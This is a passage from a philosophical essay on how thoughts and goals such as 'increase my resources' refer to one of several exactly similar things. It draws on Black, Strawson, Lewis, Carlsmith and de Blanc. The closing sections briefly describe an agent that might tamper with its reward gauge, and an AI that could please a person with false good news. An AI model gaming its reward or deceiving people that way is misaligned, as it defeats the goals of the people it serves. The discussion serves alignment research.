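| (A, D′) | (A′, D) | No |
| (A′, D) | (A, D′) | No |

No symmetry takes (A, D) to (A, D′), because such a symmetry would have to move D to D′ while leaving A in place. A qualitative relation such as "draws on" can therefore hold between A and D but not between A and D′, even though no qualitative property distinguishes the two depots.

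Max Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952), the dialogue that introduced the two iron spheres, also has a more everyday example. The critic of Leibniz's principle imagines a universe in which a plane divides space and everything on one side has an exact duplicate on the other, including the Battle of Waterloo. The principle's defender asks whether a man's twin would then marry the twin of the man's fiancée, and the critic agrees that he would. The two brides are alike in every respect, but nobody would say that the twins' marriage made it unclear which bride the man had married.

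(Because mirror twins would have their hearts on opposite sides, the critic then switches to a universe that is symmetrical about a central point, where he thinks that twins would both be right-handed or both left-handed. In three dimensions this is a mistake, since moving every part of a right hand to the opposite side of a point produces a left hand. The plain's half turn avoids the problem.)

Duplicates can also be spread over time. Adams describes a universe in which infinitely many exactly similar events come before and after each event. Someone there who thinks "my breakfast was cold" has infinitely many earlier and later counterparts who think the same about their own breakfasts. The symmetries of this universe shift its whole history forwards or backwards by some number of repetitions. Any shift that moves the breakfast also moves the thought, so the thought can still be about one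 breakfast.

### One observer between two depots

We now remove both agents, leaving two plain, box-shaped depots with the reserve between them. A single observer is on top of the reserve, with one depot to its left and the other to its right. It looks like a person but is exactly mirror-symmetric inside and out, with its heart in the middle and no preferred hand. A reflection that swaps the depots also swaps the observer's hands and eyes, but leaves the observer as a whole in place.

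Light from both depots reaches the observer, and both eyes contribute to a single state in the middle of its brain, which it would express as "that depot". The reflection leaves this state in place and swaps D with D′, so by the test the state can't refer to either of them. The state bears the same causal relations to D′ as to D. A closer look or a longer acquaintance wouldn't help, since the observer would gain it equally with both depots.

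The observer can still think about the reserve, because the reflection leaves it in place, and about the two depots as a pair, because swapping them gives the same pair. It could want both depots to be full, or want more grain in one or the other without caring which, but it can't want more grain in *that* one. Black's critic points out that we can know there are two things without being able to tell one from the other. For example, two similar magnetic poles very close together produce a field that shows there are two, even if nobody can examine either separately.

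The observer can't single out one depot by thinking "the depot on my left". The reflection also swaps its hands, so a thought in the middle of its brain can't single out one hand either. A word like "left" is useful to people only because their two sides differ, for example in the position of the heart or in which hand they write with.

The test applies to tokens, and a symmetric thinker can have tokens that aren't themselves symmetric. Suppose each half of the observer's brain has its own thought "that depot", fed by the eye on its side. The reflection swaps the two thoughts, so one can be about D and the other about D′, as with A and A′. But the observer would then be more like two thinkers sharing a body, and it still wouldn't have a thought about one depot that could guide the whole body.

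If the observer has a mole on one hand, only the trivial symmetry leaves the observer in place, so the test no longer rules out a thought about D. But the mole makes no difference to the state in the middle of the observer's brain if that state came about exactly as it would have without the mole. The observer has to use the asymmetry somehow, for example by thinking of "the depot on the side with the mole". So a causal theory may leave a thought without a definite object even in a world with no exact symmetry, if its asymmetries play no part in the thought.

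### Naming one of Black's spheres

Elgin (2025) calls the two spheres a canonical counterexample to Leibniz's principle. In the dialogue, the defender begins, "Consider one of the spheres, *a*", and the critic interrupts to ask which one. The defender finds the question foolish, like replying "Which?" when told to take any book off a shelf. The critic answers that he knows how to take a book off a shelf, but not how to identify one of two spheres alone in space.

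The test explains why the interruption is fair. The defender's "*a*" is a token he utters, and he has no causal connection with the imaginary spheres. Swapping them changes nothing about him or his word, so the word can't single one out. He can single out one of the books because he can reach out and touch it.

The critic allows that a visitor could enter the spheres' universe, see one on his left and call it "*a*". But he insists that this would change the universe, and that it wouldn't give the defender a name for either sphere in the universe as it was before. The defender could equally well stipulate that "*a*" is the sphere that would be the first to get a red mark if someone came along and made one. This is like asking people to consider the first daisy on a lawn that a child would pick if a child came along, which doesn't distinguish any daisy from the others now.

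The defender tries again by imagining a traveller who has named the spheres Castor and Pollux. Surely, the defender argues, the traveller's arrival didn't create the property of being two miles from Castor, so the property must have already existed, even if nobody could name it. The critic replies, "You can't speak, but you won't be silent." I think they are arguing about different things. Anyone who accepts Adams's view that being a particular thing is more than having certain qualities can agree with the defender that the property already existed. It doesn't follow that anyone could refer to it before the traveller came.

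Near the end, the critic mentions in passing that the observer has to be asymmetric. A mirror-symmetric visitor who arrived exactly halfway between the spheres, with one at each hand, would be no better off than the observer between the depots. Having a front and a back was enough on the symmetric plain but isn't enough against a reflection. An ordinary human visitor could still manage, because his heart is on one side or because he could turn his head.

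### The view from a chessboard

Strawson discusses a symmetric world in the "Monads" chapter of *Individuals*. Debuiche (2019), in *Strawson, lecteur de Leibniz*, explains that Strawson's opponent there is a "possible" Leibniz, who may differ from the real one. This Leibniz thinks that the basic things in the world are minds or something like them. He tries to identify each one without demonstratives, by describing the entire universe as it appears from that mind's point of view. Strawson replies with the example of a chessboard. If the universe is repetitive or symmetric, different points of view can give views that are exactly alike, even if each view takes in everything there is.

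An ordinary empty chessboard has four symmetries that preserve its pattern of dark and light squares: leaving it as it is, a half turn, and a flip about each of the two long diagonals. (A quarter turn puts dark squares where light ones were.) No square stays in place under all four, so any pure description of one square also fits at least one other. For example, the view is the same from b1 and a2, the squares next to the corner a1 along the two edges, and from g8 and h7, the squares next to the opposite corner. The 64 squares fall into twelve groups of four and eight pairs, and all the squares in a group or pair have exactly the same view.

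Suppose a round counter on the board could think. On b1, every nontrivial symmetry of the board moves it, so it can single out any square by its relation to "here". On the corner a1, a flip about the diagonal through a1 leaves the counter in place but swaps b1 with a2. From there it can single out only the eight squares on that diagonal. The other 56 form 28 pairs, and it can't think about one member of a pair without the other. The counter can pick out its own square as "this square" wherever it sits, but how many others it can identify from "here" depends on its position.

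Strawson then drops this objection, because the minds in his version of Leibniz's system aren't located in a shared space. Each has only a private space, so two of them can't look at the same board from different squares. But he sees no reason why any number of minds shouldn't have exactly the same states, unless God prefers to avoid repetition. In his view, a system whose basic things can be told apart only by appeal to God's preferences can't be a conceptual scheme for human beings, and one without space or time has no place for particulars at all. The symmetry test supports a milder conclusion, that if two minds had the same states and no relations to anything else that could separate them, no third mind could single out either of them, but each could still think "I".

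Debuiche objects that the historical Leibniz applied his principle to complete, real things, not to abstractions such as a geometrical chessboard. He also thought that people need experience to learn which individuals exist, and she finds places and dates in his description of Caesar, as Strawson would expect. These points are reasonable as history, but they don't affect what the counter can think about, because for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the actual world could have such a pattern.

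### A copy made from A

Any duplicates in these arrangements had been there all along. Suppose instead that A has lived alone for years beside D, which it calls Granary. One night a machine scans A and builds an exact copy, B, at the opposite end of the plain, next to a new depot, E, which matches D down to its 10 units of grain and the scratches on its door. In the morning, a half turn would swap A with B and D with E and leave everything looking the same. But the half turn is not a symmetry of the history, because A's state caused B's but not the reverse. The test therefore rules nothing out, and we have to look at the causal links.

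B wakes up and thinks "Granary is running low". A gave D that name, and B got the name from A through the machine. If a scan can pass on a name as a conversation does, then on Kripke's account B refers to D, a place B has never been. B also meets Kripke's condition about intending to use the name as before, since B believes it is the one who used the name before.

"My" doesn't depend on this history, so if B starts drawing on E that morning, B's "my depot" refers to E. So the thought "Granary is my depot" is true when A has it and false when B has it, although the two agents are in exactly the same internal state. If A filled Granary last summer, B will seem to remember doing so, but B's thought "I filled Granary last summer" is false because B didn't exist then.

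The name "Granary" may eventually stop referring to D. After B has spent ten years looking at E and calling it Granary, most of the information B associates with the name will have come from E. On Evans's view, B's use of the name will then refer to E, much as "Madagascar" came to refer to the island, and for some of those years there may be no fact about which depot B means by it. By contrast, "my depot" refers to E from the first morning.

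Copying can also be symmetric. Suppose the observer on top of the reserve calls the reserve Store. A machine destroys the observer and, in the same instant, builds two copies of it, one beside each depot. The reflection is now a symmetry of the whole history. When either copy thinks "Store", it refers to C, because both copies inherited the name from the same observer. The reflection leaves C in place, as the equation requires. "My depot" refers to D in one copy's thoughts and to D′ in the other's. But before the machine started, the observer couldn't have thought about D by thinking "the depot I will have tomorrow", even if it knew exactly what the machine would do.

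### Chance

An observer with equal links to two depots might escape this symmetry if something happened to only one depot. This can't happen if the world starts out symmetric and its laws are deterministic and symmetric. Let *w* be the state of the whole world at one time, and let *T* take each state to the state an hour later. Symmetric laws treat matching situations alike, so *T*(*s*(*w*)) = *s*(*T*(*w*)), which has the same form as the equation for reference. If the world starts out symmetric, *s*(*w*) = *w*, so *T*(*w*) = *s*(*T*(*w*)), and the world is still symmetric an hour later. The observer can't even walk towards one depot, since any reason for a step that way would be an equal reason for a step the other way.

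Black's critic faces this difficulty when he suggests that the twins might one day start to behave differently. The defender accuses the critic of changing his own example, and the critic withdraws the suggestion. Under symmetric deterministic laws the twins could never start to differ, but under laws that involve chance they could. For example, the laws might make a spark equally likely to strike either depot, and it might then strike D.

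After the spark, the observer can single out D. One of its eyes saw the flash and the other didn't, so when the observer thinks "the depot that sparked", the thought has a link to D that it lacks to D′. A chance event in the observer's brain would also work if it made the observer turn its head towards D. And since the atoms in any real body move constantly, no real observer would stay exactly symmetric for even a moment.

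But a later event doesn't settle what an earlier thought was about. Suppose the observer thought "I want more grain in that depot" at noon, and the spark struck D at one o'clock. The causes of the noon thought were all in place by noon, and they included D and D′ equally. At one o'clock the observer could form a new want about D, and might sincerely say that it had wanted to fill D all along. But if the spark had struck D′, it would have said the same about D′. The noon thought could have been about D only if it had been something like "the depot where a spark will strike first". That description would have fit D because of where the spark later struck, regardless of the observer's links with the depots.

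### Reference as a brute fact

The equation rests on the assumption that reference depends only on qualitative facts, including causal ones. Breckenridge and Magidor deny this in *Arbitrary Reference*. They hold that when a mathematician says "Let *n* be an arbitrary number", *n* refers to an ordinary number, perhaps 58 or 2,345,043, but nobody can know which. Similarly, if Jill says "Let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman", "Pierre" might refer to Jacques Chirac, even though nothing about Jill's behaviour, brain or surroundings makes it refer to him. In another possible world that differs only in facts about meaning, "Pierre" refers to Nicolas Sarkozy instead.

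If they are right, *f* need not treat matching things alike. In their example, Alice sees two bottles on a table and says to herself, "Let Jake be an arbitrary bottle on the table." The observer could do the same with the depots, and its word would then refer to one of them. Black's critic would not allow this. He says you can name a spider in his garden by catching it or describing it uniquely, but not just by thinking. He compares people who believe otherwise to mathematicians who thought the Axiom of Choice would really let them choose a member of a collection without any criterion.

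The observer couldn't find out which depot it had named. Breckenridge and Magidor compare asking why with asking why nobody can know how a coin will land if the toss is truly undetermined. Most people accept the explanation that nothing in the present state of the world determines the result. One might object that anyone can look once the coin has landed. They reply that the facts after the coin lands determine how it landed, whereas the facts after Jill's stipulation don't determine who Pierre is any more than the facts before it did.

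Breckenridge and Magidor's main evidence comes from everyday reasoning. Suppose that somebody loves everybody. Let John be such a person, and let Jane be anyone. Then John loves Jane, so somebody loves Jane. Since Jane could have been anyone, everybody has somebody who loves them. The names "John" and "Jane" seem to mean something here, but it's hard to say what. On their view, the names refer to two ordinary people, and not knowing which people is an advantage, because it keeps the reasoner from relying on anything peculiar to Jane. They compare this to a hiring committee, which judges applicants more fairly if the files leave out race and gender.

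This evidence is weaker than it first seems. Haze (2016), in *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, starts from the surely true premise that there is something smaller than London to which nobody has ever referred. Someone who reasons from it in the usual way picks a name for such a thing and concludes, using that name, that it is smaller than London and that nobody has ever referred to it. If the name referred to the thing, this conclusion would be false as soon as she drew it, yet she seems to have reasoned perfectly well. Breckenridge came to think that his joint account with Magidor was wrong about names like "John". He proposes, in *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition*, that we use such a name to refer to something that only supposedly fits the premise. Arbitrary reference could still exist elsewhere, and Boccuni and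 Woods, in *Structuralist Neologicism*, use it to explain how words for numbers refer.

Breckenridge and Magidor also apply their view to two exactly similar spheres. They acknowledge that one could say nobody has succeeded in naming either sphere, so they offer the two square roots of minus one as a better case. The roots are as alike as the spheres, but mathematicians say many true things using the name "*i*", so it is awkward to claim that the name doesn't refer to anything.

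But another explanation is that mathematicians don't need a fact about which root "*i*" names. Swapping *i* and −*i* is a symmetry, so an algebraic statement such as "*i* times *i* is minus one" is true whichever root we take the name to stand for. A goal about one depot does need such a fact, because it has to determine whether a delivery to D alone is an improvement. So where the causes are symmetric, anyone who thinks the observer has a goal about just one depot has to posit a brute fact.

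Such a fact would be a difference between the depots, since the observer's goal would be about one of them and not the other. It would be like the red mark that a visitor could put on one of Black's spheres, except that nobody made it, nobody could see it and it would have no effect. The observer would walk, look and store grain exactly as it would if the goal were about the other depot. I can't see a contradiction in this, but it seems much simpler to say that the observer has no goal about just one depot. Even if there were such a fact, the observer's causal links with the depots wouldn't make the goal about D.

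## Does a goal about "my resources" have to be about particular things?

Philosophers often take Strawson's duplicates to show that some of our thoughts have singular content. On that view, A's goal can concern D and not D′ only because D is part of the goal's content. Openshaw argues that the duplicates show only that our thoughts must be anchored in our own surroundings, and that a thinker could meet this requirement without referring to anything.

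He explains anchoring by asking which parts of the world can make a thought true or false. "It is hot here" depends only on the region around the speaker. "This is the only hot region" depends on every region, since a hot spot anywhere else would make it false. Anchoring requires that if a thought depends on only one limited region, that region is the thinker's own. This is only a rough guide, because someone can point at a distant hillside and say "That place is hot." A thinker with just pure descriptions would follow this rule only because none of her thoughts would depend on her own region alone. On the plain, either depot could make "Some depot is leaking" true.

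Openshaw then describes an imaginary language called Egocentric, an idea he takes from the logician Arthur Prior. It has no names and no words for "I", "here" or "now". One of its sentences is simply "Working". No part of this sentence stands for a worker or a time, so taken by itself it is neither true nor false. The rule for judging it supplies what is missing:

- "Working", as *s* uses it at time *t*, is true if and only if *s* is working at *t*.

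The language can also have a word WILL, which changes the time at which we judge a sentence, so that "WILL Working" is true if the speaker is working later. The rule for judging the sentence mentions the speaker, but no word in the sentence refers to him. By contrast, on Kaplan's account, the English word "I" puts the speaker into the content of what he says.

Suppose A and A′ speak Egocentric and have a sentence "Leaking", which is true if the speaker's depot is leaking. If D leaks and D′ doesn't, then A speaks truly and A′ speaks falsely, although both use the same sentence with the same content. The state of D′ doesn't affect whether A speaks truly, because A doesn't draw on D′. So A is anchored even though no word in A's language refers to D or to A.

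We can define a fuller content for each use of a sentence by filling in the speaker and the time, but Openshaw points out that we don't have to. A theory of Egocentric can include them in the content or leave them out, and the sentences are true on the same occasions either way. So the fact that A is anchored doesn't tell us which sort of content A's sentences have.

Egocentric speakers can talk only about themselves. To remove this limitation, Openshaw allows sentences with blanks, such as "Sitting(*x*)". When Alice looks at Leonard the cat, he fills the blank because she is in contact with him, and her thought is true if he is sitting. Someone looking at another cat can have a thought with the same content but with that cat in the blank. Openshaw admits this is only a sketch, but it shows how thoughts about other things might also be anchored without singular content.

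In "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry had already suggested that some ordinary beliefs work like this. He imagines the people of Z-land, who never travel or hear from anyone elsewhere. They say "It is raining" and pick up their umbrellas, but they have no name for Z-land and never think of it as one place among others. They don't need to, since the rain they see and the rain that wets them fall in the same place. Perry says that their belief *concerns* Z-land without being *about* it. They would need a way to represent Z-land only if they began to deal with rain in other places.

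*The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*, a reply to Perry, argues that even in English "It's raining" expresses something that doesn't include the place. Listeners look for a place because they care about things that depend on it, such as whether they get wet, whether the carrots grow and whether the roads are slippery. Similarly, A goes short when D runs low but not when D′ does. So A's goal needn't contain anything that stands for D, as long as A's shortages and its attempts to relieve them involve the same depot.

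Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, holds that *all* belief consists in ascribing a property to oneself. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis concludes that each has failed to ascribe to himself a property he has, which for one of them is living on the tallest mountain. If a madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume, he believes just what Hume believed, because both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but only Hume had it. As Holton (2005) points out, the self comes in through the attitude and not its content. Ascribing a property in this sense always means ascribing it to oneself, so the property needn't mention anybody.

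Critics object that the account now depends entirely on "ascribing to oneself" and that nobody has explained what this is. For a creature that acts, part of the explanation may be that its beliefs and wants guide only its own body, as when A wants grain and A's legs move.

### One content or two?

The property theory, as stated in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Turner, 2009), applies to desire, hope and fear as well as belief. In one of Lewis's examples, two gods know exactly which world is theirs and like it as it is. If one of them also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want to have a property that only one of the two has, without wanting the world to be any different.

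There are therefore at least two ways to describe what A and A′ want:

- A wants D to gain grain, and A′ wants D′ to gain grain. The contents differ, because each includes a particular depot.
- Both want to be drawing on a depot that gains grain. The content is the same, and we judge whether the goal has been met by looking at whoever holds it.

If two units arrive at D, A is better off by its own standard and A′ is not, under either description. Under one, this is because D is part of A's goal, and under the other, it is because A, who holds the goal, draws on D.

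Lewis prefers the shared content because he thinks we say what someone believes or wants mainly to describe the state of her head, and so to help explain what she does. A and A′ are in exactly similar states and do the same things, so describing them as wanting the same thing explains why each of them, when short of grain, walks to the nearer depot.

But a shared content can hide a conflict. Two sisters who each want the last slice of cake for themselves want the same thing in Lewis's sense, and that is why they quarrel. We need to know what they have in common to predict that both will reach for the plate, and we also need to know who holds which want to say which of them got what she wanted. We need both kinds of fact for the two-depot world too. Kaplan's distinction between character and content lets us record them either as one content with two holders or as two contents.

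### When someone exchanges the depots

The descriptions have different implications if the depot that A draws on changes. Suppose workers swap D and D′ one night, putting each exactly where the other stood. In the morning A draws on D′ and A′ draws on D, and neither notices. Two units of grain then arrive at D′. If A's goal has D in its content, A is no better off by its own standard, and the delivery has helped A′. If A's goal is to draw on a depot that gains grain, the delivery has helped A.

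Which verdict is right depends on what sort of thing the goal is for. If a bank moves a saver's money to an account with a new number, she doesn't miss the old account, because she wanted money. But if a kennel gave a dog owner an exact copy of his dog, he would want the original when he found out, and his goal "keep my dog healthy" had been about that animal. Resources are usually more like money, since people want them for what they can do with them. So it is natural to read "increase my resources" as a goal that moves to the new depot.

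"My" can still pick out more than one relation. Lewis notes that someone who says she wants a cat might want its company or legal ownership of it, and that we make clear which by stating the whole content of her desire. Likewise, A might want more grain in the depot it draws on or in the depot it legally owns. If the workers exchange the depots but not the title deeds, A draws on D′ but still owns D.

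A goal that stays with D doesn't need D in its content either. Its content could be "*x* gains grain", with *x* permanently set to D by A's past dealings with it. A goal that moves to the new depot could have the same content, with *x* set each morning to whatever depot A draws on. So the exchange shows which relation fixes the depot we judge the goal by, and whether that relation can later pick out a different depot, but it doesn't show whether the goal has singular content.

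The blank also avoids a difficulty for Lewis. He says that someone has a belief about a thing by ascribing to herself the property of standing in a certain relation, such as seeing, to just one thing of the kind she has in mind. Openshaw objects that she could then never imagine, about that thing, that she didn't stand in that relation to it. If wishes work the same way, A couldn't wish, about D, that A had never drawn on it. But that wish seems possible, and even reasonable if the grain is mouldy. A can have the wish if its contact with D fills the blank without being part of the content.

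It is not always clear who or what holds a goal. *The polysemy of "I"* (2026) argues that first-person thoughts have no single stable anchor. "I" might pick out whoever has the thought, whoever acts, whoever perceives, or a body, and these needn't be the same. Suppose a surgeon swapped the brains of A and A′ overnight, and A's brain, now in A′'s body, had the goal "top up the depot I used yesterday". The goal would concern D if its holder goes with the brain, and D′ if its holder is the body. For ordinary agents these candidates coincide, so the question hardly arises.

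### Three readings of "my resources"

So far "my resources" has meant the holder's own depot. Someone who found only the words "increase my resources" written on the side of A might consider other readings. They might mean every depot that fits A's description of its own, such as "a depot that an agent of this kind draws on". They might also mean the reserve C, if A thinks of that as the common store from which it may draw in an emergency. Suppose someone delivers two units to just one of the stores:

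| Where the grain arrives | A's goal, if it concerns A's own depot | The goal of A′, if it concerns its own depot | The goal of either, if it concerns every matching depot | The goal of either, if it concerns the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Better | No change | Better | No change |
| D′ | No change | Better | Better | No change |
| C | No change | No change | No change | Better |

Only the own-depot reading requires us to know who holds the goal. A pure description is enough for the others. "Every depot that an agent draws on" covers both D and D′, and "the store halfway between two depots" fits only C. (We shouldn't describe C as "the store with 6 units", because that description would stop fitting C as soon as the goal succeeded.) On these readings A and A′ rank all outcomes the same way, so they can't conflict over what they want, though they may still disagree about how to get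 it.

If A values every matching depot, a fire at D′ would set back A's goal as much as a fire at D, even if A had never heard of D′. If the universe contained a million duplicate plains, A's own depot would be a tiny part of the total. Most people who want more savings would be surprised to learn that their goal also depended on the savings of duplicates in distant galaxies. The same thought made Strawson's case seem worrying, and it is a good reason to take the own-depot reading as the default. But some goals are meant to be general, as when a doctor wants patients like hers to recover, including those she will never meet.

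### Sending grain

The readings lead to different conduct when an agent can affect both depots. Suppose that A and A′ may each send 1 unit to the other's depot, where it arrives as 3. Both depots hold 10 units at the start, so the possible results are:

| | A′ sends | A′ keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A sends | D has 12, D′ has 12 | D has 9, D′ has 13 |
| A keeps | D has 13, D′ has 9 | D has 10, D′ has 10 |

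If A values only its own depot, D, and counts only what its act causes, it keeps its unit. Keeping leaves D with 13 units instead of 12 if A′ sends, and 10 instead of 9 if A′ keeps, so D has one more unit either way.

If A values both depots equally, it sends, because sending takes 1 unit out of D and puts 3 into D′, which adds 2 to the total whatever A′ does.

A may also send if it values only its own depot but expects its duplicate to act as it does, because it then compares 12 with 10.

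(If A's goal concerns the reserve, it has no reason to prefer either choice.)

The Parent's Dilemma, which *Solving Prisoners Dilemma* (2005) quotes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, has the same structure. Two parents who can't communicate can each either give their own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a somewhat greater one. Each parent does best for their own child by helping that child directly, but both children would do better if each parent helped the other. The dilemma arises because "my child" refers to a different child for each parent. If both parents wanted only that the two children do well, each would help the other.

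Two agents that want only grain for themselves and consider only what their own actions cause will both end up with 10 units when they could have had 12. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, describes self-interest as collectively self-defeating in such cases, because when everyone follows it correctly, everyone does worse by its own measure. The goal is still coherent, since it is clear which outcome each agent would prefer.

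Whether A *should* expect its choice to match its duplicate's is a question about rational choice. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* describes two copies of a computer program that receive the same inputs and can't do different things. Each wants money only for itself, and can either take a thousand dollars or send the other a million. Carlsmith thinks each copy should send the million, and he takes the case as evidence against causal decision theory, which roughly tells an agent to choose the act that causes the best results.

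Some of Carlsmith's readers disagree. One says that "control" is the wrong word, because the copies' choices are merely correlated and an earlier event produces both. Another points out that if the program is in fact going to keep the money, "if you had sent it, your twin would have too" supposes something that the set-up makes impossible, so one could equally prove that the twin would have kept it. That is a fair objection to treating Carlsmith's conclusion as proved, but it applies equally to the case for keeping. A's reason for keeping relies on the results with 13 units in one depot and 9 in the other, which can never happen on the symmetric plain with deterministic laws. Comparing the two results that could happen seems to me the better guide here, though a defender of causal decision theory will insist that A's act doesn't change what A′ does. This dispute is about how A should pursue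 its goal, not about which depot the goal concerns.

The matching needn't be perfect. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that two agents need to share only the procedure they use to make this decision. A might therefore expect a match even if A′ remembered last summer's harvest differently.

Another of Carlsmith's readers observes that a copy could draw the whole situation on its whiteboard without being able to point out which copy it is, and concludes that it must be *both* copies. If A were both agents, "my depot" would cover both depots and A would have an obvious reason to send. But A's inability to mark itself on a drawing doesn't show that A is two agents, and if D leaks, only one of them runs short.

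### What does A's choice reveal?

Sending is consistent with two goals, and an agent with one of them might keep its unit instead. So we can't infer A's goal from this choice unless we also know how A reasons and what it expects A′ to do. If A understands the situation and keeps its unit, we can probably rule out that it values both depots equally. If it sends the unit, we can't tell whether it cares about D′ at all.

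Repeating the experiment with other amounts doesn't help as long as A expects a match. After any matching pair of choices, the two depots hold the same amount, say *x*. An agent that values only its own depot tries to maximize *x*, while an agent that values both tries to maximize 2*x*, which is largest exactly when *x* is. The two agents will therefore make the same choice every time.

We can try to separate them by letting only A choose while A′ sleeps. If A values both depots, it will send, since 9 and 13 add up to more than 10 and 10. If it values only its own depot, it seems to have no reason to send, because A′ has no choice to match. But suppose a coin toss decided which of them would sleep. Before the toss, an agent that cared only about its own depot would have wanted both to be the kind that sends, because it would then have been equally likely to lose 1 unit or gain 3. If A acts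 on what it would have wanted before the toss, it sends. To rule this out, we would have to make sure that A′ could never have had the choice, and that A knew it.

Even then we wouldn't know whether A's goal stays with D or moves with A, because A draws on D in all these experiments. To find out, we could swap the depots overnight, tell A, and see which one it tries to fill.

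## Can such a goal be written into a world model that does not say who "I" am?

An agent may also have to restate its goal because it has adopted a better model of the world, even if the world itself hasn't changed. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep some region of space at a certain temperature, which is a goal about the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment.

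One solution is to state the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whichever model it uses. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfying because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that. For example, an agent that wants a high reading on its grain gauge might tamper with the gauge.

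### Carrying a goal from one model to another

In de Blanc's models, the environment is in one of a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol, such as "left", the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on that state. A utility function *U* gives a score to each state of the old model, but not to the states of the new model.

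Suppose a map φ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. We can then score a new state by applying *U* to its old counterpart. De Blanc looks for the φ that best preserves how the models behave. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate that result back with a second map, we should get as close as possible to the new model's prediction. The same should hold when we start from the old model, and the two models should also predict similar sensor symbols. He chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

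De Blanc's example is a corridor that the agent thinks is four squares long. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and matched the new centre square about equally with the two old middle squares. The translated goal gives the right-hand square a score of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

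However, the corridor is symmetric, so swapping "left" and "right" leaves everything else unchanged. A mirror-image map would send the agent to the wrong end. De Blanc's method avoids this only because both models use the same motor and sensor symbols with the same meanings. If the method also had to match the symbols in one model to those in the other, the mirror-image map would score exactly as well as the correct one.

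### Two maps of the plain

Suppose A starts with a model that contains only A and one depot. A state of this model is the number *n* of units in the depot. Eating lowers *n* by 1, a delivery raises it, and A's gauge reads *n*. A wants *n* to be high, so *U*(*n*) = *n*.

Then A learns about the second agent and the second depot. A state of its new model is a pair of numbers, (*n*, *n*′), for the stocks in D and D′. The model includes both agents and everything each of them does, but it is impersonal, meaning that it lists its particulars without marking one of them as "me". Two maps lead back to the old model:

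- φ₁(*n*, *n*′) = *n*, which places the agent at A;
- φ₂(*n*, *n*′) = *n*′, which places the agent at A′.

Both maps reproduce the old model's behaviour exactly. When A eats, *n* falls by 1 and A's gauge shows the new number, and the same is true of A′ and *n*′. Translating in the other direction is imperfect, because a model with one depot doesn't determine what is in the other depot. The error must be equally large for both maps, because φ₂ is the half turn followed by φ₁, and the half turn doesn't change how the new model behaves.

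The two maps give different goals:

| Units in D and D′ | Score if the agent is at A | Score if the agent is at A′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 and 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 and 12 | 10 | 12 |

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how they label their states, so he can't choose φ₁ just because it comes first on a list. Averaging the two maps, as his program in effect did for the corridor's middle square, would make A care about both depots equally. Any score that depends only on the structure of the new model must rate "12 and 10" the same as "10 and 12", because the half turn takes one to the other. A's goal rates them differently, so no method can turn it into a scoring of the impersonal model's states.

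Fixed symbols would break the tie, as they did in the corridor, if we knew that the agent's symbol "eat" moves A's jaws and not those of A′. But knowing that amounts to having a mark for which one is "me". De Blanc's models always have such a mark, since each has a place where the agent's symbols enter and leave. He treats the symbols as fixed by the agent's "embodiment" and leaves open what to do if someone replaces its sensors or motors.

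### Putting the pointer into the model

According to causal theories, the new model so far leaves out what makes A's goal about D. The goal is a state of A's memory, *t*, caused by A's dealings with D. We can add *t* and its causal links to D, but an accurate model must then also include *t*′, the matching state in the memory of A′, with matching links to D′. The model now describes two links of the same kind and, as with any description of a causal link, nothing in it determines which is A's own. Adding A's whole program doesn't help, because A′ runs the same one.

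*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant discuss two robots of the same design, both called Emmy, that run the same program and have the same experiences. They say an Emmy might take herself to control both robots or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around "yourself". They also note that an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and that the agent then has no well-defined input and output channels. De Blanc's method relies on such channels.

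Researchers on artificial agents also discuss the pointers problem. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* begins by observing that people care about latent variables, which are things they infer and don't sense directly. Someone might want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether he is. An AI that tried only to raise her estimate of his happiness could satisfy her with false good news. To serve what she wants, it has to know what in the world, or in its own better model, corresponds to the variables in her model. Some of these variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, may correspond to nothing.

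Wentworth is mostly concerned with kinds of thing. He says "tree" points to a pattern found in many places, which an alien with a very different model could also recognise. That concept still works if there is a second forest, but "my depot" has to pick out one of two depots that fit the same pattern. He also assumes for simplicity that the agent has a "full-blown Cartesian boundary", meaning it is separate from its environment, so the agent does not have to be located in the model.

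He and David Lorell have since proved a result about when a concept survives a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations with the same probabilities but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- once we know its value, one observation gives no further information about another;
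- each observation is enough by itself to determine its value.

For example, we can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any of several widely separated chunks, and once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help us predict those of another. If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's meets the first condition, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell show that this is guaranteed only for natural variables, and that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

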